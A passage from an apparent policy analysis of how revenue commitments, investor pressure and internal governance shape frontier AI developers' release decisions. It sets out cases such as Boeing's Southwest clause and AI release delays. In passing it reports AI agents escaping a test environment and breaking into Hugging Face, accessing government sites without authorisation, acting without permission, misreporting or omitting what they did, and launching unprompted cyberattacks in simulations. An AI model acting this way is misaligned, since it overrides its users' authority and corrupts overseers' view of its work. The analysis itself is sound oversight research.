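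Hermle and Leicht argue that a developer can stay at the frontier only by spending enormous sums on computing, which only large technology companies and profit-seeking investors can supply. If those backers thought a developer might withhold a finished model for reasons beyond its legal liability, they would do better to fund a less cautious rival. A company that starts out caring about safety must therefore behave like any other profit-maximiser or lose the computing it needs. Hermle and Leicht point to OpenAI, whose board tried to remove Sam Altman and failed after Microsoft came close to taking most of the company's staff and computing. They conclude that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient."

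If they are right, the formula leaves out lost future investment. A six-week delay might cost the developer $3.0 billion in sales and then much more in investment, because backers would have learned that it is willing to hold a model back.

Gallagher thinks events have supported the argument. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to those capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But his account still supports Hermle and Leicht's point that commercial pressure can reach the people who interpret the test results, which is the point that matters most for a sign-off.

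Other evidence from 2026 counts against them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to slow down. Two months later, investors bought a record $81.3 billion of the company's shares. On the day trading began, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over releases and to resist business pressure. Such a promise is easy to make, and the buyers may not have believed it, but it evidently didn't deter them.

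Backers also have less power over Anthropic than Hermle and Leicht's argument requires. The founders control 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, so shareholders who disliked a delay couldn't outvote them. Amazon and Google can't easily take Anthropic's computers away either, though they could decline to invest more.

The size of a developer's cash reserve may also matter. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a mathematical model of competing AI developers. In the model, giving firms more resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can then work on safety and capabilities together. This result is theoretical, but it fits the cash comparison. A developer with enough cash to cover almost two years of compute bills is less vulnerable to pressure from impatient investors than one that must raise money next quarter.

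Hermle and Leicht's argument is therefore much more convincing for a year-long delay than for a six-week one. A developer that went a year without a new model could lose its customers and, eventually, its funding. A six-week delay would cost Anthropic a small fraction of its cash, and backers who have put in tens of billions of dollars would gain little by punishing it.

### The cost of releasing a harmful model

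A developer has to compare the cost of a delay with the losses it might prevent. Suppose a harmful release would cost the developer $50 billion, and six more weeks of testing would lower the chance of one by five percentage points. The delay would then be worth $2.5 billion to the company. That is more than the $2.175 billion it costs if half the capacity is redirected, but less than the $3.0 billion it costs if the computers sit idle. Whether the same safety evidence justifies waiting therefore depends on what the company has arranged to do with its computers.

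Both the $50 billion and the five percentage points are hard to estimate, and the calculation includes only the company's own losses. If other people would suffer another $200 billion of harm, the delay is worth $12.5 billion to everyone combined, and waiting is clearly right under every contract in the table. In such cases, a company that counts only its own losses will release too early even if it calculates them correctly.

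The Boeing 737 MAX shows how large the losses on that side can be. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft, and Boeing lost billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Years earlier, Boeing had signed a contract that put a price on one of the safety decisions about the aircraft.

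### Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines

Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the Boeing 737 MAX, wanted its pilots to be able to switch between it and the previous model, the 737 NG. In a December 2011 contract, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX it delivered if the pilots could not fly the two "interchangeably" for any reason. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required simulator training or more than 10 hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse the training expenses beyond 10 hours. These terms appear in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee.

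The committee put Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million. That matches $1 million for each of the 34 aircraft Southwest already had in October 2019, the 246 it had on firm order and the 115 it had an option to buy. Without the options, the exposure is $280 million.

The FAA made its provisional decision on training in August 2016, more than four years after Boeing took on this liability. During those years Boeing treated avoiding simulator training as a design objective. In July 2014 it announced that pilots of the older model would not need a simulator course. The committee found that this objective limited some safety features that might have led the FAA to require simulator training, including a synthetic airspeed indicator.

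Boeing also had evidence that pilots might need more training. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". MCAS was the flight-control software that later played a key role in both crashes. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test. The FAA approved computer-based training that it estimated would take about two hours. In January 2020, after the crashes, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

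The Southwest contract's contribution is harder to determine. The two most senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they took no part in negotiating it and were largely unaware of it. Boeing had also marketed the MAX to other airlines on the same basis. Simulators were so scarce that Boeing's chief technical pilot warned in 2015 that a stricter requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers. Boeing would have wanted the same answer from the FAA even if Southwest had never asked for the clause. The committee documented a commercial goal that shaped the aircraft's design but did not trace any particular design decision to the $1 million.

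Even so, a reviewer should look out for clauses like this one, because the payment depended on a safety finding rather than a date. With an ordinary lateness penalty, the developer can pay for six more weeks of testing and then release with whatever safeguards the tests show are needed. Boeing, however long it spent on tests, would have owed the money on every aircraft it delivered to Southwest unless the FAA reached the conclusion Boeing wanted.

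An AI developer could sign a similar contract that doesn't mention safety. Suppose it promises a drug company a large discount if the next model refuses more than a few of the company's biology requests. If the safety team later finds that the model needs strict biology classifiers, releasing it with them would trigger the discount, so the developer would have a financial reason to judge the model less dangerous than it is. The finance department can calculate the discount exactly in advance, as Boeing could with Southwest's $1 million, but it can only guess at the cost of an accident before one happens.

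## Checking the record of releases and delays

House investigators had Boeing's contract with Southwest and still couldn't trace a particular design decision to it. Outsiders studying AI releases have less evidence, because no published account examines a developer's contracts alongside the safety review of a particular model. The table lists eleven episodes since 2022 in which a developer went ahead after a doubtful or hurried review, or held something back.

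| Case | Planned date | Commitments then pending | Who decided | Safety evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Unknown | Microsoft funded OpenAI and supplied its computing; terms unknown | Microsoft, by most accounts | Required review not complete | Test went ahead |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Unknown | As above | Disputed | Unknown | Released |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | May 2024 | Unknown | OpenAI's leaders | Nothing that triggered a fallback plan | Released on time |
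| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic | Might help novices make biological weapons | Released with stricter safeguards |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Mid-July 2025 | Unknown | OpenAI | High-risk areas needed more tests | Released in August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None published | Google's minimum payments began that month | Anthropic | Strong hacking ability | Selected organisations only |
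| OpenAI training pause, August 2026 | Unknown | Not public | OpenAI | Agents' break-in; next model possibly "Critical" at hacking | Two-week pause; largest run on hold |
| OpenAI training pause, September 2026 | Unknown | Not public | OpenAI | Agents exceeded their instructions | Restart date unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | October 2026 | Not public | OpenAI | Did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests | Held back |
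| Anthropic's pause on general releases, autumn 2026 | Unknown | About $900bn, mostly for computing | Anthropic | Misuse filters below standard | In force on 30 November |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | November 2026 | As above | Anthropic | No incident; security work unfinished | Moved to January 2027 |

### The reviews of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI and Microsoft once shared a safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019 and provides computing power for its models, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. Both companies therefore stood to gain from a release.

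In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the board had cleared it. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes The New Yorker's account, in which an employee took Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Sam Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it, though it isn't clear that he knew. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leadership wasn't told at the time. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in India, then confirmed it after The New Yorker published its article.

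*The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, describes another dispute from that winter. Altman told directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo reached court. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a sworn deposition that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Hagey's book tells the same story and identifies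 the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. When he asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, about this, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But as Piedmont Exedra explains, the lawyer had asked Schizer to assume the facts, so his answer is not evidence that Altman skipped a review.

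The verdict doesn't help establish what happened either. The judge had warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. There is sworn testimony that the chief executive misinformed a senior colleague about whether a model needed review, but nobody has established whether the board eventually reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, or what it would have found.

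No witness is reported to have linked the episode to a contract. But OpenAI had an audience waiting, because it unveiled GPT-4 Turbo at its first developer conference.

### Testing that had to fit a launch date

OpenAI's safety staff had to rush their tests of GPT-4o. Employees told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the company's leaders had set a May launch date and that the team had about a week for testing. One complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

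The Sun Journal carried a more favourable account from a company representative. He said he realised in April that time would be tight and agreed a "fallback plan" with Murati and other leaders, under which OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team then rehearsed for a few weeks and scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that everyone could start as soon as the final model arrived.

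If that is what happened, it was quite a good plan. The safety team could have rejected the final version without cancelling the launch, which would have made a refusal far less disruptive. But the plan wouldn't have given them more time, so a week of testing would still have missed a problem that takes three weeks to find.

Testing times seem to have kept shrinking. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. That month OpenAI also updated GPT-4o, and an employee boasted that it was "the quickest we've shipped an update to our main 4o line". The company withdrew the update within days because the chatbot agreed with almost anything users told it. OpenAI later wrote that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off,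 but that it launched anyway because people in user trials liked it. This is one of the few cases in which a developer has admitted overriding its own testers' concerns, though OpenAI's account doesn't involve a contract.

### Rules that changed or bent before a release

Anthropic published version 2.2 of its safety framework on 14 May 2025, according to the company's changelog, and released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. Because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons, it released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards that no earlier Claude model had needed.

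Obsolete accused Anthropic of abandoning its 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy specifies which capabilities would require ASL-4. Obsolete countered that the original promise also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which the policy still lacked. Anthropic also denied that it could change the policy at will, since its board has to approve revisions.

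If Anthropic is right about October 2024, it dropped the promise seven months before the release, so the launch date is a poor explanation for that decision. The May revision is more awkward, because it loosened a security standard a week before the company first had to meet it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that the new text no longer required Anthropic to stop employees from stealing the model if they already had access to the systems that process it.

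Gallagher collects three more disputes, and in each the developer settled a doubtful point in favour of release.

- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, a rating that should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). OpenAI said its framework was ambiguous and required these only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics who read the text found no ambiguity.
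- Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode the same month, and its score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said the evaluations of the older model applied, then said Google had run additional ones.
- xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

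Gallagher reports nothing about contracts in any of the three.

### Karnofsky on the pressure to find a model safe

Holden Karnofsky has described this pressure from within Anthropic. He joined full-time in January 2025 to work on its framework and led the rewrite that dropped the promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing one of two capability thresholds within two years, one for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the other for AI research. Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold would have triggered the promised pause, which Karnofsky thought would do the public little good.

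He thinks Anthropic made no unreasonable calls, but says he has "felt the pressure" when judging whether a model had the dangerous ability and whether the safeguards would be strong enough in time.

Anthropic's commitment resembles Boeing's clause with Southwest because in both cases a particular safety finding triggered a large burden on the company. Boeing accepted that burden to win a customer, while Anthropic had imposed it on itself in the name of safety, but the people interpreting the tests had much the same incentive to avoid the finding. GovAI warns that this incentive could give outsiders a misleading picture of the risk.

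Karnofsky wanted to remove the automatic consequence, so that staff could report a high risk without shutting the company down. Critics replied that this also removed the reason many people had trusted the policy. On the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another complained that nobody was discussing the financial interests of the people who had weakened it.

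Karnofsky is a brother-in-law of Anthropic's chief executive, and he was defending a policy change he had pushed for. Saying that the old policy created harmful pressure helps his case for the new one, and saying that no unreasonable decisions resulted helps the company. Still, it would have been easier for him not to mention the pressure, and I know of no reason to doubt that he felt it.

"No unreasonable calls" is also a weaker assurance than it sounds, because when the evidence is inconclusive, pressure could change a judgement without making it unreasonable. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

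### Models and training runs that developers held back

Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. Developers have since held back several models and training runs, although the first well-known delay came before his prediction.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the launch of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Altman announced that the release planned for the following week would wait for more safety tests, because the company couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late. The delay cost little in sales, since the company was giving the model away.

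Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, according to thezvi. Anthropic had published no date for a general release, so outsiders cannot tell how long it waited. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that Mythos Preview had lacked.

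OpenAI's first training pause came after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August the company determined that its unreleased Astra model might have "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its framework. *The Price of Safety Claims*, an unsigned blog post, explains that development must stop at this level until the specified safeguards are in place.

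OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It put its largest planned run on hold with no end date, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers.

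EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman linked the pause to an earlier commitment to step in when capabilities outpaced safety. The pause counts against Karnofsky's prediction if an indefinite hold on the largest run is "significant". But *The Price of Safety Claims* reports that Altman also said products due soon would not be affected. In the cost-of-delay formula, OpenAI gave up research time and very little immediate revenue, and it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

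Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) links the decision to mounting reports of agents going rogue. Neither article gives a restart date.

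### GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision was less abrupt than the timing suggests. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), and no report mentions a launch at the conference. Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, suspects that the company arranged the news to lower expectations for the event.

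The model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. In some tests it misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users about its work. None of the reports identifies who made the decision or indicates whether anyone argued for release.

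OpenAI could refuse this release more easily than most. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. GPT-6.1 would have replaced a flagship that was a few weeks old, so OpenAI gave up only what customers would have paid for the improvement. Reece did expect the delay to disappoint some users whom Anthropic had been winning over with a cheaper model.

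The earlier decision to release GPT-6 Astra was commercially much bigger. On the day OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than two older OpenAI models, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Two decisions are too few to establish that OpenAI holds back a model only when doing so costs it little money, and GPT-6.1's worse results in OpenAI's own tests could also explain the difference.

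OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. This failure is close to one of Jain's two complaints about GPT-6.1. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent that substantially reduce the omissions. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that stopped GPT-6.1 or whether OpenAI changed the standard.

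### Anthropic's delays after its share sale

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced two delays that press coverage has sometimes treated as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but Scripps News reports that they apply to the early training of the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computers that better protect its models from theft, and it may wait longer if progress by January is poor.

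Anthropic had also paused the general release of new, finished frontier models and pushed back some launches because it found that its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models. It had limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei called these delays "costly" but didn't give a figure, the models' names or their original dates.

The pause on releases matters more for judging a sign-off than the training delay does, although the delay got more news coverage. A sign-off exists to decide whether a company should hold back a finished model because of a finding about its safeguards, even though that means giving up sales it could be making now. A company that postpones training has no finished model to sell yet.

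The training delay may not add much safety either. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, roughly a twentieth of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so much of the progress presumably does too. The estimate covers only how fast the technology advances, so the extra security work could still be worthwhile.

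### How much the cases can prove

Anthropic paused its releases when it had about $900 billion of commitments and had just sold shares to the public. This is evidence against the claim that such contracts make refusal impossible, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that they make refusals harder or shorter. No delay of known length lasted more than about six weeks, and several affected products that earned little or had a recent substitute. The earlier arithmetic suggests that a developer with plenty of cash can absorb delays of that size, but there is no known case yet of such a developer holding back its main product for six months.

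The timing also doesn't fit a simple account in which signed contracts lead to weaker safety reviews. The doubtful reviews of GPT-4 and the rushed tests of GPT-4o came in 2022 to 2024, before the largest computing deals, and most of the delays came after those deals. But scrutiny grew over the same period. The delays of autumn 2026 followed the Hugging Face break-in, and Beaumont notes that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A company has commercial reasons to be careful after a public embarrassment. These delays may therefore be better evidence of how developers behave under scrutiny than of how independent their reviewers are.

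The public record also leaves out most of the failures. A developer that delays a model for safety can announce it and take the credit, whereas one that overrules a tester has reason to keep quiet. Suppose one company's staff raise four serious concerns in a year and each leads to a delay, while another company's staff raise forty and four lead to a delay. An outsider would see four delays at each company. The public learned about the GPT-4 Turbo case only through a boardroom fight, a biography and a lawsuit, and most overruled concerns will not be exposed by events like these.

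Published documents don't connect the release decisions to the contracts. Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's contractual obligations but not how it made any release decision, and the published accounts of its safety tests don't mention those obligations. OpenAI has published even less about its contracts. To find out whether a particular obligation influenced a particular release, an investigator would need the contract, the test results and the minutes of the meeting where the release was decided, all from the same few weeks. No one has published all three for any of the eleven cases.

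## Deciding who inside the company can stop a release

An investigator trying to understand the minutes of a release meeting would also need to know who in the room could have stopped the release. A developer can give that power to its chief executive, a named risk officer, a staff committee, a board committee, or outside trustees. It can also divide the power among several of them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

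A chief executive can enforce a decision to block a release, but has usually also approved the contracts that make blocking it expensive. Staff know the model well, but they would have to refuse the people they work for. Directors can overrule the chief executive, though they meet only occasionally and rely on managers for much of what they know. Trustees depend on the company least, but they also have the least direct access to the test results.

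| Who | Who appoints and dismisses them | Who pays them | What they see | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The board | The company; often a large shareholder too | Whatever staff report | The board |
| Risk officer (Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer) | Not stated in Anthropic's policy | The company | Risk assessments, staff complaints, major contracts | Not stated; decides jointly with the chief executive |
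| Staff committee (OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group) | Management | The company | Test results and planned safeguards | Management |
| Board committee (OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee) | The board | Not reported | Management's briefings, and any reports it demands | Presumably the full board |
| Outside trustees (Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust) | The other trustees | Not reported | Risk reports and regular briefings | Founders and employees together, on some matters |

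The column on pay leaves out shares, which make up most of the money. Dario Amodei held about 245 million Anthropic shares at the end of September 2026, including some options, according to Financial Express. They were worth about $27 billion when trading opened at $111.50 in November. If a delayed launch cut the share price by 5%, he would lose about $1.4 billion on paper. His own loss would be nearer $270 million, because the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Safety staff who own shares have the same incentive to avoid delays, on a smaller scale.

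### OpenAI: staff advise, managers decide, directors can delay

OpenAI staff write two reports, one on what a model can do and one on its planned safeguards. They send both to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several parts of the company. The group judges how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place, then makes recommendations to the company's leaders, as OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* explains.

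The leaders make the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the rule that makes them responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". They can also decide without the group's participation, so the group can only advise.

OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, and the company's published framework also lets the board reverse a decision. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four committee members: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman left the committee that year.

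OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, so much of what it knows comes from the people it may have to overrule. The committee also meets safety staff regularly and can demand reports, but a director has to know that a test exists before asking for its results. If managers brief the committee two days before a launch and leave out an inconclusive test, the committee has no reason to use its formal powers.

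### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. It first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and it made commitments to them. According to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, the central commitment was that safety and security decisions must come before financial considerations.

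The agreement with California also protects Kolter's access to information. He sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, not the company's own board, but he may attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. He and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, are the only people named in the document.

Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers that his committee already had, but they probably made those powers harder to remove. OpenAI could once have changed the committee's role on its own, but now it would have to explain the change to two state attorneys general. A promise to put safety first is harder to enforce, because a manager who wants to release a model will usually argue that it is safe enough, rather than that money matters more.

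Kolter described the committee as able to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". In 2024 OpenAI called this power "authority", which is stronger than a request. Kolter may have been speaking loosely, but a company drafting such a power should specify whether the committee can order a delay or only request one. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff.

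AI Brief, an unsigned newsletter, reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had reorganised the committee and moved safety evaluation mainly into its technical organisation, but it cited no document. OpenAI's own descriptions of the committee date from 2024 and 2025, so they can't confirm or rule out a change in 2026. According to those descriptions, OpenAI's staff were already doing the evaluations and its leaders were already briefing the directors, which makes the report less striking. If OpenAI had taken away the committee's power to delay releases, it would have undone a key part of its agreement with California. The claim is unconfirmed and too weak a basis for judging OpenAI's sign-off.

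### Anthropic's officer, board, trustees and founders

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. Before they decide, specialists draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. Afterwards, the two tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust what they decided. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the October 2024 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, criticised the procedure as little more than these two people deciding, which is still true of most decisions.

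Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives the officer an unusually broad job. He approves relevant development and release decisions, makes sure safety work has enough resources, interprets the policy when it is unclear, and receives complaints that the company has broken it. He also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, a duty with no counterpart in OpenAI's published descriptions of its committees. This review is the obvious place to catch a clause like Boeing's before anyone signs it, but Anthropic's only example of a major contract is a deployment partnership. The policy doesn't specify whether computing contracts count, or whether the officer can block a contract or only comment on it. A revenue condition like Broadcom's might pass the review, since it doesn't contradict any safety rule.

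Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer is meant to make decisions or to challenge the people who make them. On paper he does both. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), still counts the chief science officer among those with a veto. If Kaplan still holds the post, both people who sign off are founders with about 240 million shares each. Neither is independent of the company's success, however careful they may be. The policy also doesn't cover what happens if they disagree.

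Anthropic gives its other employees some ways to raise concerns without going through the pair. At least 200 of them see the full risk reports. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and a complaint about the officer must reach at least one board member. Employees can use these channels to expose a problem, but not to hold back a model.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The press coverage doesn't report whether the committee can delay a release. The full board can overrule or replace Anthropic's chief executive.

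The Trust is meant to have five independent trustees, who hold one special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Trustees pick their own successors, so investors can't vote them out. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave them the right to call for an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

The trustees' strongest power, replacing directors, is too slow to stop an ordinary release. To stop a launch planned for Friday, they would have to remove directors, elect new ones, and wait for the new board to instruct the chief executive. The threat of doing this could still influence him, and over a year the trustees could use the power to change who runs the company. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

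A different special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the ordinary vote. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The share lets them elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose and defeat shareholder proposals, but it doesn't give them a vote on releases. These powers would protect the chief executive from investors who wanted more caution as well as from those who disliked a delay. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees own shares that would gain from a successful launch.

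### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that could review safety decisions. Version 3.0 replaced their names with "appropriate governance function", according to Stelling and colleagues. The councils may still do the same work, but an outsider can no longer tell who appoints the reviewers or whether the head of a product team could overrule them.

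Microsoft delegates risk decisions to designated senior executives. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework doesn't clearly define the officer's duties. Microsoft commits to reviewing the framework every six months and lets staff raise concerns anonymously, with protection from retaliation. The framework also falls under the company's ordinary corporate governance, including independent internal audit. One advantage of using existing auditors is that they have other work, so their jobs don't depend on AI releases. It isn't clear whether they examine the risks themselves or only check that staff followed the procedure.

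### What twelve companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including Meta, Amazon, xAI and the four above. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another the rest, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

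The twelve companies had a median overall score of 18%, with Anthropic first at 34% and OpenAI at 33%. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, three companies scored 25% for roughly similar roles, and the other eight scored 0%. On internal audit, Microsoft scored highest with 50%, while seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0%.

The companies scored better on external audits. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising yearly external audits, while Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI 50%. But Anthropic's reviewers check only whether the company followed its own procedures, so a dangerous release could still pass their review. G42's score also calls for some caution because SaferAI, which employed most of the researchers, had helped G42 write its framework, as the researchers disclosed.

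Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on having a written procedure for go/no-go decisions, but seven scored 10% or less on committing to have someone whose job is to challenge management.

The researchers scored written frameworks, so a company could do well with an excellent framework that it ignores, or badly with a vague one despite having a strong safety team. They also marked against an ideal, which partly explains the low totals. Their scores for Anthropic use its May 2025 policy, which predates the rewrite and the new board committee. Still, low scores are hardest to excuse on governance, because banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, while nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is safe. A company that copied the best governance practice from each of its peers would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

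### Safety rules that loosen when rivals go ahead

Several companies have reserved the right to relax their rules if a competitor releases something dangerous first. A reviewer can then lose the grounds for refusing a release even though the model hasn't changed.

Suppose Anthropic's reviewers refuse to approve a model because its biology classifiers are too easy to defeat. Two weeks later, a rival releases an equally capable model with no classifiers at all. The refusal stands under a fixed rule, but if the rule depends on what rivals do, managers can argue that anyone who wants dangerous biology help will use the rival's model, so releasing Anthropic's would add very little risk. The reviewers then have to assess the rival's model, which they may not have tested, and they will probably hear this argument in the same week that customers start leaving for the rival.

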